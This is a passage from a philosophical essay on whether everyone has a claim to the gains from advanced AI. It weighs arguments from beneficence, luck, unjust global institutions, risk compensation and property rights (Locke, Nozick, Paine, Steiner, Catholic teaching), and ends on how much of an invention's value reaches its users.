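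Consequentialism gives poor support to the idea that everyone has a claim to the gains. Suppose a developer has $10 million to spend on giving people access to a medical model. Reaching a person in a city costs $10, while reaching a person on a remote island costs $1,000 because the island needs a satellite link. The money could reach a million city dwellers or 10,000 islanders. If each person would benefit equally, a consequentialist would spend the money in the cities until everyone there had access. The islanders might get nothing, and on this theory nobody would have wronged them.

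Gabriel and Kasirzadeh prefer a weaker principle that people with many different moral views could accept, which is that anyone who can achieve something extraordinarily good without giving up much ought to do it. Volvo, for example, gave up some royalties when it let other manufacturers use its seat belt design, and this helped save a great many lives.

#### How should we measure the cost?

Frontier models cost billions of dollars to build, so a developer could reply that the cost of sharing is not small. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that the cost should be compared with the gain. If sharing a technology would cost its developer $5 billion and bring others $500 billion in benefits, the cost is only 1 percent of the gain. The philosopher Richard Miller, whom they cite for the opposing view, thinks the absolute size of the burden always matters and that no gain to others, however large, can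 cancel it out.

Miller's view better matches what most people think individuals are required to do. Someone who gave up both legs to save a thousand strangers would lose little compared with what the strangers gained, but most people would call this heroic rather than required. If only the ratio of loss to gain mattered, the weaker principle would be almost as demanding as the consequentialism it was meant to replace.

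However, a company's loss of revenue is not much like the loss of a leg, because its owners share the loss and many may hardly notice it. Five billion dollars could ruin a young company but would be a modest expense for one that earned hundreds of billions a year. So even on the absolute view, a very profitable developer could owe a great deal.

Sharing an existing model also costs its developer less than the original investment suggests. The developer has already spent the money on chips and salaries, so sharing costs only the computing power that extra users need and the revenue the developer gives up. However, developers might invest less if they expected to have to share.

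Bostrom and colleagues imagine an economy so large that just 5 percent of its output could pay every person on Earth $40,000 a year and provide them with excellent health care and other services. With 7.6 billion people, the income alone would cost about $304 trillion a year, so world output would have to reach about $6 quadrillion. That is 50 to 75 times its 2017 level, depending on how one adjusts for prices. Output per person has doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, and at that pace the six or so doublings needed would take about 210 years. Bostrom and colleagues think advanced AI could bring about this growth much sooner.

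In a world that rich, they argue, whether the people in control are generous at all matters more than how generous they are. An extremely rich state could give everyone a good life with 0.1 percent of its income, while one that gave nothing could leave billions of people poor. This is the most persuasive case for the weaker principle, but it depends on growth that has not happened yet. The principle demands less of a company that has useful models but is still struggling to cover its costs.

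#### A duty without a claim

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh describe claims based on beneficence as uncapped, because they can apply to any benefit and don't require anyone to be in desperate need. That is true of the consequentialist version, but the weaker version applies only when the good at stake is very large, so it loses force as people become better off.

A more serious problem is that a duty to do good doesn't necessarily give anyone a right to benefit from it. Suppose a woman ought to give some of her income to charity, and she gives it to a hospital in Peru. A hospital in Nepal may need the money just as badly, but she hasn't taken anything that belonged to it. Similarly, a duty to do good could make it wrong for AI developers to keep all the gains, even if those gains don't belong to everyone.

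### The luck of birth

No one chooses where they are born, yet birthplace greatly affects how people's lives go. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite UNICEF figures showing that a child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before age five than one born in a high-income country. They also cite the researcher Max Roser, who found that it is almost impossible to earn a rich country's average income in places where output per person is below $1,000 a year.

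The argument also relies on the principle that it is unfair for some people to be worse off than others through no fault of their own, a view philosophers call luck egalitarianism. If this unfairness gives well-off people a duty to reduce it, and access to advanced technology strongly affects people's prospects, then sharing the technology is one way to carry out that duty.

One advantage of this argument is that it doesn't require anyone to show why some countries are poor. The differences in child mortality are well documented, and they are just as unfair to the children whatever caused them. The argument also still applies after everyone's basic needs are met, as long as some people have worse prospects because of where they were born.

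Still, this argument doesn't give everyone a claim. A healthy child of rich parents in Norway has been extremely lucky, so it implies that she owes something to other people and has no claim herself. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh are right that the argument applies to everyone in the world, but it gives some of them obligations rather than claims.

#### From unfairness to duty

Critics are most likely to reject the step from unfairness to duty. Suppose astronomers discovered a planet whose people were much poorer than people on Earth and had never had any contact with them. A luck egalitarian would consider the inequality unfair and think that people on Earth had a reason to reduce it. Many others would call it a misfortune and might want to send help, but they wouldn't think people on Earth had been keeping something that belonged to the other planet's people. Robert Nozick, for example, believed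 that such duties arise only when someone has wronged somebody else or agreed to something.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that people disagree about this, but reply that fairness matters a lot in ordinary moral life. It does, but most everyday complaints about unfairness involve people who already have some relationship, such as siblings, colleagues or citizens of the same country, so they don't settle what complete strangers owe each other.

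It is also not obvious why the unlucky should have a claim on technology, when money might help them more. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that earlier general purpose technologies, such as steam engines and electricity, did much to determine which countries became rich. They add that rich countries are not transferring enough money to make up for bad luck, so people who control powerful technology have more reason to act. This is a good reason for AI developers to help, but people who made their fortunes in oil or property would have the same duty, because they have also been lucky.

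### Unjust global institutions

People on Earth, unlike those on the imaginary planet, trade with each other and live under many of the same economic rules. Several philosophers have argued that this changes what people owe each other. They start from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Under its difference principle, inequalities in wealth and income within a society are just only if they benefit its worst-off members.

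Charles Beitz argued that the same principle should apply to the whole world. If countries depend on each other enough to form one scheme of cooperation, he reasons, national boundaries "do not mark the limits of social obligation" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice*, 2013). On this view, the owners of AI companies could become very rich only under rules that did as much as possible for the poorest people in the world. This requirement would apply even if the companies had done nothing wrong, and it would continue after poor people reached a decent minimum.

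Thomas Pogge and Iris Marion Young make a more critical argument, that the existing rules are unjust. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give three examples from this literature:

- Trade rules often protect industries in rich countries while exposing those in poorer countries to competition.
- Other countries let whoever controls a government sell its natural resources, even if that person seized power by force and keeps the money.
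- People whom multinational companies harm abroad often have no effective way to sue them.

Young argues that everyone who helps keep an unjust system going shares responsibility for changing it, and that those with more power may have more responsibility. AI companies have a great deal of power, and they benefit from global supply chains. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh conclude that these companies should use their technology to make up for some of the injustice.

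#### How much do the rules explain?

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh regard the extent of poverty as strong initial evidence that the institutions are unjust, citing about 650 million people affected by hunger and 150 million children with stunted growth. These figures show how much people suffer, but not what causes it. Rawls believed a country's wealth depends mainly on its own political culture and how well its institutions work. If he was right, fairer trade rules would help less than Pogge expects.

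The argument doesn't depend on global rules being the main cause of poverty, however. If the rules cause even a tenth of it, they harm a very large number of people, and those who made the rules and profit from them bear some responsibility. Uncertainty about how much poverty the rules cause affects how much these people owe more than whether they owe anything.

It is harder to see why AI should provide the remedy. The obvious way to correct an unfair trade rule is to change it, and AI companies didn't write most of the rules. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that governments have failed to act and that technology is an unusually powerful way to raise living standards. They also quote the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who warn that AI could reverse the gains developing countries have made from joining the world economy. If it did, for example by replacing the work that poorer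 countries sell abroad, AI companies would be contributing to the harm and would have a much more direct duty to repair it. So far this is a forecast, and Korinek and Stiglitz stress that policy could prevent it.

### Exposure to risk

One argument is that everyone has a claim to the gains because everyone would bear the risk. Bostrom and colleagues assume that creating superintelligent AI would involve some risk of human extinction. They give the example of a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but would share that risk, although nobody asked for her consent. In their view, fairness therefore entitles her to a proportionate part of the gains if the technology succeeds. This argument doesn't depend on poverty, luck or the history of world trade.

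They generalise this into a Risk Compensation Principle: when some people's activities put others at risk, policymakers should consider arranging compensation for the risk itself, especially if nobody could compensate the victims afterwards. Extinction is the extreme case, since it would leave no one to pay or be paid, so any compensation has to come from the outcomes in which people survive.

A simple calculation shows how much this might be. Suppose AI has a probability *p* of killing the girl, her life is worth an amount *V*, and she receives a payment *b* if she survives. Her expected loss is *pV* and her expected gain is (1 − *p*)*b*. For the gain to be at least as large as the loss,

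*b* ≥ *pV* / (1 − *p*).

If *V* is $1 million, she should receive about $10,100 for a 1 percent risk and about $111,000 for a 10 percent risk. Multiplied by the world's population, even the smaller figure comes to about $80 trillion.

No one should take these amounts literally. Economists often estimate the value of a life from what people will pay to avoid danger, and a poor family cannot pay much. That method would give the girl far less than a child in Zurich for the same risk, which seems wrong. The payment also doesn't have to be in cash. If AI cured diseases that would otherwise have killed her, she might already have received more than enough.

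This argument comes closest to covering everyone. The lucky Norwegian child is in as much danger as the girl in Azerbaijan, so she has a claim too. The argument also identifies who should pay, which is the people who create the risk. Unlike beneficence, it gives each person a complaint of her own if she receives nothing.

This argument's main weakness is that people disagree enormously about the size of the risk. A developer who thinks the chance of catastrophe is one in a million would owe each person about a dollar by the same formula, which is too little to count as "something significant". Developers who publicly warn that AI could cause extinction would find it harder to argue that the risk is so small.

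People also impose risks on each other in ordinary life. Drivers endanger pedestrians, but most people either drive or benefit from others' driving, so the risks and benefits roughly balance out. The girl in Azerbaijan has no such arrangement with AI developers. Bostrom and colleagues add that charging innovators for every risk they create, without rewarding them for the benefits they give others, could discourage valuable experiments.

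If the danger is large, compensation may not be enough. Paying a stranger wouldn't make it permissible to play Russian roulette with her life. The argument shows that people who take such risks owe something to everyone else, but not that they may take them.

Bostrom and colleagues also give a self-interested reason for sharing. When nobody knows who will develop superintelligence first, almost everyone has reason to agree in advance to share the gains, much as people buy insurance. Most people would rather be certain of a comfortable income than have a small chance of a vast fortune. But a company or country that is confident of its lead has much less reason to agree.

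### Why humanity and not fellow citizens?

Even if the gains from AI should be shared, a government might share them only with its own citizens, as some American plans would. Many philosophers believe people owe their fellow citizens more than they owe foreigners. John Rawls, Thomas Nagel and David Miller each give a different reason for this view.

#### The case for national priority

Rawls applied the difference principle only within a single society. *The Law of Peoples* (1999) sets out eight principles for relations between well-ordered societies, which he called peoples. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these include respect for human rights and a duty to help societies whose circumstances prevent them from having just or decent institutions. The list does not include anything like the difference principle. In Rawls's view, once every society can govern itself decently,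 some may be much richer than others without injustice.

Rawls gave an example of two equally rich countries. One decides to industrialise and save more, while the other prefers a slower, more pastoral life. Some decades later the first is twice as rich. Rawls thought it would be wrong to tax the first country to benefit the second, because each had freely chosen its path. Someone could say the same of a country that invests heavily in AI and another that decides not to.

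*The Problem of Global Justice* (Nagel 2005) argues that citizens can demand a justification for economic inequalities that the law allows, because the state forces them to obey laws and pay taxes and does so in their name. They are both subject to the law and, in a sense, its joint authors. Mises Wire quotes Nagel's explanation that arbitrary inequality is objectionable because citizens are "fellow participants in a collective enterprise of coercively imposed legal and political institutions". There is no world state, so on this view people in different countries cannot demand this justification of each other. Nagel does think that everyone has a duty to relieve extreme suffering and respect basic rights anywhere in the world.

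The philosopher Brian Barry raised a related objection to Beitz, that trade benefits both sides but doesn't make them members of a single society. People traded pottery and weapons in prehistoric times, but Barry saw no reason to regard the Beaker Folk of ancient Europe as forming "a single cooperative enterprise with their trading partners", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. By this reasoning, a customer in Brazil doesn't gain a claim to a share of an American AI company's profits by buying a subscription.

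David Miller starts from the premise that people live in particular national communities, which survive only if their members are willing to give them special support. In *Justice for Earthlings*, Miller (2013) argues that principles of justice come from particular social settings, and that national boundaries therefore make global justice different from justice within a society. For instance, judging whether two people have equal opportunities requires understanding the cultural constraints on their choices. In an extract in Cambridge University Press' *Into the Intro Justice for Earthlings* (2013), he writes that no single principle, such as luck egalitarianism, could "capture the richness of human thinking about justice". Miller thinks that people do have obligations to foreigners, but that these differ from their obligations to compatriots and are usually weaker.

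#### The cosmopolitan replies

Cosmopolitans, who believe that principles of justice apply to the whole world, reply that Rawls's own reasoning extends across borders, even though he did not accept this. Rawls objected to inequalities based on race, sex or class because nobody chooses them. Pogge calls nationality "just one further deep contingency" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Even if the pastoral country in Rawls's example chose its path, a child born there afterwards had no say in the decision.

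Nagel could answer that arbitrary inequality becomes unjust only when a state imposes it. But states also use force against people who are not their citizens. Border guards keep foreigners out of countries where they could earn far more. The TRIPS agreement, which is part of world trade law, requires courts in countries such as Kenya to protect the patents of foreign companies. If an AI company patents a drug that its model discovered, Kenyans may have to pay its price or do without. Their government had only a small part in writing these rules, so by Nagel's own reasoning, imposing them on Kenyans seems to call for more justification rather than less.

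Cohen and Sabel (2006), in *Extra rempublicam nulla justitia?* (Latin for "no justice outside the state?"), reject the choice between full equality and mere humanitarian aid. They point to bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the International Labour Organization, which do more than organise voluntary exchanges but much less than govern the world. Relations through such bodies could create duties stronger than charity but weaker than those between citizens. According to Harry (2005), in *Nagel's Atlas*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, A. J. Julius goes further, starting from Nagel's own assumptions and concluding that justice is global.

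Other cosmopolitans question whether practical difficulty is a good reason to limit justice. In *Justice, international*, Barry and Matravers (1998) respond to the objection that nobody could reasonably expect people to meet such demanding obligations under present political conditions. If that is true, they argue, it shows only that those conditions are incompatible with international justice. Barry had rejected Beitz's claim that trade creates a duty to share, but he still thought rich countries owed poor ones a great deal.

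Smith defends the argument about state power in *A normative foundation for statism*. He accepts that critics have found its foundations weak and tries to supply better ones. He bases it on freedom from domination, meaning freedom from other people's unchecked power. On his view, this explains why citizens of the same state owe each other a degree of equality that they don't owe to foreigners.

#### What national priority would change

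Rawls, Nagel and Miller give good reasons to think that citizens owe each other more than they owe foreigners. Their arguments are strongest against the claims based on luck and on Beitz's global difference principle, both of which treat inequality between countries as unjust in itself. Much of the human rights argument still stands, because all three philosophers accept some duty to people in severe need.

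They also have little effect on the argument from risk. A parent may spend more on her own children than on her neighbour's, but she may not endanger the neighbour's children and ignore them afterwards. A duty to compensate people for endangering them doesn't depend on sharing a state with them, so a country that pursued superintelligence would owe something to the girl in Azerbaijan even if it owed its own citizens much more.

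Inequality can also matter on Rawls's view if it prevents peoples from dealing with each other as equals. If one country gained such a large lead in AI that it could dictate the terms of treaties, Rawls would have a reason to reduce the gap even if nobody was starving.

A person who puts fellow citizens first can have a good reason to keep most of the tax revenue from AI at home, because money spent abroad can't also be spent on them. That person has much less reason to keep AI's discoveries at home, because fellow citizens can still use a discovery after it is shared.

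### How far each argument reaches

| Argument | Is it universal? | Is it capped? | Which disputed facts does it depend on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human rights** | Everyone has the rights, but only people with unmet needs have a claim | Yes, at a decent minimum that may rise with technology | Whether AI is an important means of meeting basic needs |
| **Beneficence (strict)** | Everyone's good counts, but no particular person has a claim | No | How sharing would do the most good |
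| **Beneficence (weaker)** | It covers anyone whom developers could help greatly at little cost, but may not give them a claim | Not formally, but it weakens as people become better off | How large the gains are and what sharing costs |
| **Luck of birth** | No, only people born with worse prospects have a claim | Only when prospects are equal | Few, since the main dispute is moral |
| **Unjust institutions** | No, only the worst off or those whom the rules harm have a claim | For Beitz, no; for Pogge and Young, it ends when the injustice does | How far global rules cause poverty, and whether the world economy is a scheme of cooperation |
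| **Risk** | Yes, if AI endangers everyone | Yes, when the benefit matches the risk | How dangerous advanced AI is |

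## Do the developers have a right to keep the gains?

The arguments so far treat AI's gains as if nobody owned them yet. A developer can answer that it already owns them, because its staff produced them using equipment it paid for. If that is right, other people's needs may give the developer a reason to be generous, but they don't give anyone a claim on the gains.

### Locke on labour

The classic argument for this answer comes from John Locke's *Second Treatise* (1689). Locke starts from a premise that seems to favour the Central Claim, that God gave the earth to mankind in common. He then explains how one person can come to own part of it without asking everyone else. He argues that each person owns himself and therefore his labour. When someone gathers acorns or catches a hare, he joins his labour to them, and this makes them his, provided there is "enough, and as good left in common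 for others". Locke thinks requiring everyone's consent would be absurd, since people would starve waiting for it.

Employees do most of the work in an AI lab, but on Locke's view a lab that pays its engineers can claim what they make. He counts the turf his servant has cut as his property, just like the ore he has dug himself.

A lab also easily meets Locke's proviso for knowledge. Locke writes that a man who takes a good draught from a river does not injure anyone if plenty of water is left. Training a model on mathematics does not use up any of the mathematics. Chips, electricity and building sites are scarce, but the lab bought them from people who already owned them.

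Locke does limit what people may keep. If fruit rots in a man's store, he took more than his share, and the excess belonged to others. A company whose model found a cure could face much the same complaint if it neither used nor sold the cure. But this rule doesn't prevent people from getting rich. Locke thought the invention of money let people hold far more than they could use, since metal doesn't spoil.

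### Nozick on acquisition and transfer

Robert Nozick turned Locke's idea into a general theory of who is entitled to what. *A Point So Fundamental* (Lehto, 2026) summarises the theory as allowing people to appropriate unowned things and transfer them by voluntary contract, with a further principle for correcting past injustices. Under this theory, someone who acquired everything he has in these ways is entitled to all of it, however unequal the result.

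Nozick's best-known example is the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, who receives 25 cents from the price of each ticket. A million people come to watch, and he ends the season with $250,000. Each spectator had a right to the quarter and gave it willingly, so Nozick thinks no one else has grounds to object. A company with 50 million subscribers paying $20 a month takes in $12 billion a year in the same way. It also bought its chips from willing sellers and hired people who could have worked elsewhere.

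Nozick keeps a weaker form of Locke's proviso, under which appropriating something is illegitimate if it leaves other people worse off than if everyone could still use it freely. Under this proviso, a person may not take the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever he likes. The same limit applies to an owner whose water hole is the only one left after the others dry up, even though that is not his fault.

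Nozick's proviso does not restrict a medical researcher who makes a new drug from common chemicals and will sell it only on his own terms. According to Nozick, the researcher hasn't deprived the patients of anything, since other people can still get the same chemicals. An AI lab whose model designs a drug is in nearly the same position. Nozick also doesn't count losses caused by competition, so a translator whose customers switch to an AI model has no complaint under the proviso.

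Critics often point out that no lab makes its product alone. In *The Problem with Intellectual Property*, Kinsella (2026) offers the libertarian reply that making something does not make a person its owner. Factory workers don't own the goods they produce, because somebody else owned the materials before they started. If whoever owns the inputs owns the output, a lab only has to show that it owned the servers and had contracts with the staff, not that it deserves sole credit for the model.

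This argument depends on the inputs having been justly acquired. If a dictator seized a mine by force, the company that buys his cobalt gets no better title than he had, and neither does the chip maker further down the chain. Nozick knew that nobody could trace most such injustices. Lehto notes that Nozick considered a rough remedy, organising society so that its worst-off group does as well as possible. Nozick did not adopt this rule, but he wrote that nobody could use his theory to condemn a particular scheme of transfer payments without first examining the history. A developer that cites Nozick against a tax therefore has to address where its minerals and its investors' money came from. It can reply that a present holder normally keeps a thing until somebody else proves a better title, and that no particular farmer or miner is likely to prove one.

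### Do developers deserve the gains?

Developers can also argue that they deserve the gains. People who work hard, use unusual skill or risk their savings seem to deserve more than people who don't. In *Intellectual Property, Personality, and Misrepresentation*, Moore (2026) describes the intuition behind the Lockean tradition as the idea that labouring, thinking and persevering are voluntary, and that those who do them are entitled to what they produce. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh partly agree, pointing out that the principle they use against bad luck may also entitle people to gains that come from their own effort and skill.

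People normally deserve rewards in proportion to what they did. Suppose investors put $10 billion into a lab that has a one in five chance of success. A payout of $50 billion if it succeeds would let them break even on average. Doubling that to reward them for bearing the risk gives $100 billion. If the lab turns out to be worth $1 trillion, the risk they took would justify only a tenth of that.

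Luck may explain some of the rest. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh mention penicillin, which Alexander Fleming noticed in a stray Petri dish, and say that even in organised research nobody can know in advance which approach will work. Two labs may take equal risks and work equally hard, and only one may find the method that works. An investor who bought shares the week before the breakthrough contributed even less to it.

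The philosopher Edwin Hettinger argued in *Justifying Intellectual Property* (1989) that even if someone deserves a reward for producing a thing, the reward need not be ownership of it. An engineer who saves a bridge from collapse, for example, deserves a great deal, but not ownership of the bridge. The reward could instead be a fee, a prize, public funding or gratitude.

Nozick's theory allows people to be entitled to things they don't deserve. The winner of a fair lottery, for example, has done nothing to deserve the prize but is still entitled to it. His theory is therefore a better defence than desert for a developer that wants to keep everything, because desert supports large rewards but also limits them.

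### The whole value or the value added?

Locke's argument leaves it unclear how much a person comes to own by adding labour to something. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick asks whether an astronaut who clears a place on Mars owns the plot, the planet or the whole uninhabited universe. He also asks whether, if he poured a can of his tomato juice into the sea and it spread evenly through the water, he would own the sea or would just have wasted his juice.

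Robert Nozick doubted that pouring a can of tomato juice into the sea would make him the sea's owner. Training a model looks a lot like that, since it mixes the work of a few thousand engineers with the writing of many millions of people. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the lab claims the model and not the writing, which stays where it was. Locke could compare the lab to someone who fills a pitcher from a fountain that keeps running.

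Hettinger's objection is more serious. He argued that the market value of an intellectual product comes from many people's work, so the person who makes the last small change should not collect all of that value, just as the last person needed to lift a car should not get full credit for lifting it. Labour may entitle developers to the value they added, but the product's price does not measure that value. If a rival releases an equally good model free of charge, the price of the first one collapses, even though its developers did the same work.

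The Acton Institute (2007), a free-market think tank, replied to Hettinger that all the earlier contributors could get what they are due in a free market, if that means whatever willing buyers and sellers agree on. Locke illustrated how long the chain of contributors can be by listing the people behind a loaf of bread, from those who broke in the oxen and dug the iron to those who built the ship that carried the materials. The reply works well for iron and oxen, since each supplier sold to the next, but badly for a writer whose text a developer copied without asking, because she made no agreement.

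Under Nozick's theory, people have a right to offer what they own for sale and to keep what buyers choose to pay, but no right to the market value of their work. Hettinger's objection therefore does not defeat the theory. Whether the theory entitles developers to keep the gains then depends on what exactly they own.

### Why ideas differ from land

Kinsella thinks the purpose of property is to settle conflicts peacefully when two people want to use the same thing, such as a field, in different ways. One person's use of an idea doesn't stop anyone else from using it, so ideas don't cause such conflicts. Hettinger similarly asked why one person should have an exclusive right to something that everyone could use at once.

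Kinsella concludes that patents and copyrights violate property rights. A patent in effect gives its holder part-ownership of everybody else's equipment, because the holder can stop a manufacturer from using its own factory and materials in a certain way. The manufacturer never agreed to this and took nothing from the holder.

Gamrot (2026), in *A Critique of Moore's Intellectual Property Theory*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Philosophers distinguish a type, such as a novel, from its tokens, the printed copies. Gamrot argues that people cannot possess, use or labour on types. If so, engineers who train a model work only on particular files on particular machines, and their labour could entitle the lab to those copies but not to the pattern of numbers the copies share.

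Other libertarians disagree. Lehto quotes Ayn Rand, who thought patents and copyrights protect "a man's right to the product of his mind", and Lysander Spooner, who wanted them to last forever. Their best argument is that a new idea takes nothing from anyone, since people would not have had it without its inventor. Lambrecht (2015) observes in *On water drinkers and magical springs* that this changes the question from "why intellectual property?" to "why not?".

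One argument against the developers having a right to keep the gains is that patents make independent inventors worse off. Without the patent, someone who worked out the same idea alone could have used it. Nozick therefore thought that independent inventors should be free to use and sell what they invent. He also suggested that patents should expire after roughly the time it would have taken someone else to make the discovery.

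This rule would give AI discoveries little protection. The Chamberlens could have kept an exclusive right to their forceps for about a century, because Palfijn took that long to arrive at a similar design. But suppose four companies have models of similar ability, and one finds a useful molecule in March that another would probably have found by June. Under Nozick's rule, the finder would get three months of exclusive rights. A company could claim longer protection only for results that rival models were unlikely to reach.

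Lehto sees a gap in Nozick's reasoning here. When a patent expires, everybody may use the invention, including people who would never have come up with it, although the patent wronged only those who were likely to invent it themselves. And if rough guesses about what would otherwise have happened can limit a patent, it is hard to say why they can't limit ownership of land, which latecomers would also have found sooner or later. Lehto thinks this brings Nozick close to the left-libertarians, who believe everyone has a claim to natural resources.

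An AI company's right to exclude others is thus weakest for what it could share with the least loss to itself. It may keep a discovery secret, but on Kinsella's view it may not stop anybody who learns of it from using it. It owns its servers and the copies of the weights stored on them, and it may refuse to serve a customer. A burglar who takes a copy has trespassed, but it isn't wrong for a rival to train a similar model. The company's claim to income is much stronger, because income, like a field, is rival. Even so, a libertarian who rejects patents has no reason to defend profits that a company could earn only because the state kept competitors away.

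### How can one party bind everyone else?

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh question the basis of exclusive ownership. Owning yourself mainly concerns you, but owning a thing obliges everyone else to leave it alone. They ask how anyone could impose that duty on billions of strangers just by working on something, inventing it or fencing it off. They add that this is even harder to explain if other people already have claims on the thing, or if many people helped to produce it.

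Locke and Kinsella both justify owning physical things. Locke says that food does a man no good until it is his and nobody else's. Kinsella says that somebody must have the final say over each scarce object, and that its first user has a better claim than anyone who comes later. These are good reasons to respect a stranger's ownership of acorns, a fishing boat or a data centre, but they don't apply to a theorem.

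Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's reply is weaker as an argument against a company's ownership of its money and machines. The independent claims they mention come from need, luck and unfair institutions, and Nozick's followers deny such claims. A libertarian can also say that the company has already paid the other contributors. The reply shows that exclusive ownership needs a justification, but libertarians may still have one.

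Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's conclusion is fairly modest. They accept that developers may receive more than other people and reject only the moral claim to *exclusive* benefit. Few companies could keep all the benefit anyway, since customers normally gain from what they buy. The main dispute with libertarians is about people who cannot pay, such as a family that cannot afford a drug it needs that an AI model designed.

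A strict follower of Nozick can deny that the family has an enforceable claim. On this view, if the company acquired its wealth justly and has met the proviso, nobody may tax it to pay for the drug. But the company could still have a duty to help that nobody may enforce. The philosopher Peter Vallentyne, in *Nozick's Libertarian Theory of Justice*, points to a passage in Nozick's book suggesting that a person could even have a *right* to something from another without anyone being allowed to enforce it. A libertarian could therefore endorse the Central Claim in full and still oppose every law meant to carry it out.

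### If the earth began as common property

Locke thought people could take private property from the common stock without paying for it, as long as they left enough for others, but Thomas Paine thought they should pay. In *Agrarian Justice* (1797), he argued that the earth in its natural state was the common property of the human race. In his view, a farmer who cultivates land owns the improvement but not the land itself, so every landowner owes the community a ground rent. Paine proposed a tax on inheritances that would give each person £15 at the age of 21 and £10 a year from the age of 50. Both rich and poor would receive the money, because it was compensation for the loss of their share of the land, not charity.

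Modern left-libertarians have made this into a worldwide principle. Hillel Steiner, in *An Essay on Rights* (1994), and Vallentyne agree with Nozick that people own themselves, but deny that the first person to reach a natural resource may keep its whole value. Steiner argues that those who hold natural resources owe their unimproved value to a global fund in which every person has an equal share. This would include the two-year-old who contributed nothing to AI, since she has the same claim to the world's copper as anyone else.

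However, the payment might be very small. Suppose a tonne of copper sells for $10,000, and finding, mining, refining and delivering it costs $8,000, including a normal profit. Only the remaining $2,000 is the value of the copper in the ground. Similarly, most of the price of a chip pays for design and manufacture, and much of the price of electricity pays for power stations and cables.

Locke estimated that labour accounts for at least 90 percent of the value of useful products, and 99 percent for most of them. He called the materials "almost worthless". Suppose AI companies together earned $1 trillion a year. If natural resources accounted for 1 percent of that, a global fund could pay each of the world's 8 billion people $1.25 a year. Locke's more cautious estimate would put the share at 10 percent and raise the payment to $12.50, about four days' income for someone living on $3 a day.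 Either payment is hard to describe as the "something significant" that Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think each person can claim.

The payment would also depend on the resources a company uses, not how much it gains from them. If engineers halved the electricity a model needs and its revenue doubled, the company would owe less than before. An aluminium smelter could owe more than an AI lab that earns ten times as much.

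The resource share could grow, though. If AI made both skilled work and machinery cheap, land, minerals and energy would be among the few things still scarce, and their owners could charge much more for them. A rule that would return only a few dollars per person today might then return a large part of the world's income. AI companies would pay more, and so would everyone else who owned valuable land or mines.

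Mathias Risse draws a weaker conclusion from common ownership. In *On Global Justice* (2012) he argues that it gives each person an equal opportunity to use the earth's resources to meet basic needs, but not an equal share of the resources' value. On this view, a company that buys a lot of copper wrongs nobody unless its purchases, or the rules that protect them, prevent people from meeting those needs. A village that lost its water to a data centre would therefore have a stronger claim than a well-fed person who wants a dividend.

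### The Catholic doctrine

Catholic teaching on property covers more than raw materials. The Church holds that God intended created goods for everyone's use, a doctrine called the universal destination of goods, but it also defends private property. Thomas Aquinas reconciled the two in the thirteenth century by arguing that individuals may have the power to manage things, but should treat them as common when using them and readily share them with people in need. In the encyclical *Centesimus Annus* (1991), a formal letter on social teaching, Pope John Paul II wrote that the possession of "know-how, technology and skill" was becoming no less important than the ownership of land.

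Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), is about AI. It calls for robust regulation and asks developers to work for the common good rather than profit, according to the Associated Press (*Pope calls for robust regulation of AI in manifesto*, 2026). Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite Leo as part of the tradition in which humanity owns natural resources in common.

Under this doctrine, a company could own a model and still have a duty to use it for other people's good, even if the copper and electricity in its data centres were worth very little. The doctrine fits the Central Claim better than a rent on minerals does, because it applies to the finished technology. But it gives a government less guidance about amounts than Steiner's fund would, and it rests on a belief about creation that many people don't share. Locke held that belief too, so a secular developer who borrows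 his account of labour needs another explanation of why the first person to take from the earth could do so without wronging everyone else.

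## How much of the gain reaches the public already, and would sharing more slow progress?

A developer could accept that it has no right to keep all the gains but reply that it doesn't keep them all. It could argue that competition passes most of an invention's value on to its users, and that taking more from developers would leave fewer inventions to share. OpenAI's leaders expect AI to spread similarly. According to NDTV, their 2026 plan describes a future in which access to AI keeps getting cheaper, until people everywhere use it as they now use electricity.

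### The capture rate

The capture rate is the share of an invention's total social value that its developer keeps as profit. In 2004 the economist William Nordhaus estimated it for American business between 1948 and 2001, using national figures rather than following individual inventions. A firm that finds a cheaper way to make something can hold its price and keep the savings as extra profit, but if competitors force the price down, customers get the savings. Nordhaus looked for extra profit beyond a normal return on investment and found very little. Innovators kept about 7 percent of the savings at first, and competition reduced that share by about a fifth each year.

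Suppose an invention saves $100 a year. On these figures, its developer keeps $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and $4.48 in the third. Over twenty years the invention saves $2,000 and the developer keeps about $35, less than 2 percent. Nordhaus's own estimate was 2.2 percent, though later economists sometimes round it up to 3. *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus 2005) extended the method to major industries and again found that innovators captured only a tiny fraction of the gains.

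The low capture rate is an average, and it depends on rivals being able to copy. The Chamberlens had no rivals for about a century, so nobody forced them to cut their prices or train other midwives. A low capture rate can also produce enormous fortunes, since 2 percent of $50 trillion is $1 trillion.

### What users say AI is worth to them

Economists have begun to measure the same thing for AI by asking people what they would need to be paid to go without it. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) surveyed American users in July 2025 and March 2026. They asked each person whether they would give up all AI tools, such as ChatGPT and Claude, for one month in exchange for a sum chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. They then estimated how much the tools were worth to the average user from the share of people who refused each amount.

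The consumer surplus from generative AI, meaning the value people get from it beyond what they pay, was estimated at an average of $124.50 a month per adult user in March 2026, up from $98 the previous summer. Across 115 million adult users, that comes to $172 billion a year. Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* gives a newer figure of $183 billion for July 2026. All of the increase since March came from new users, because the average value per user fell slightly.

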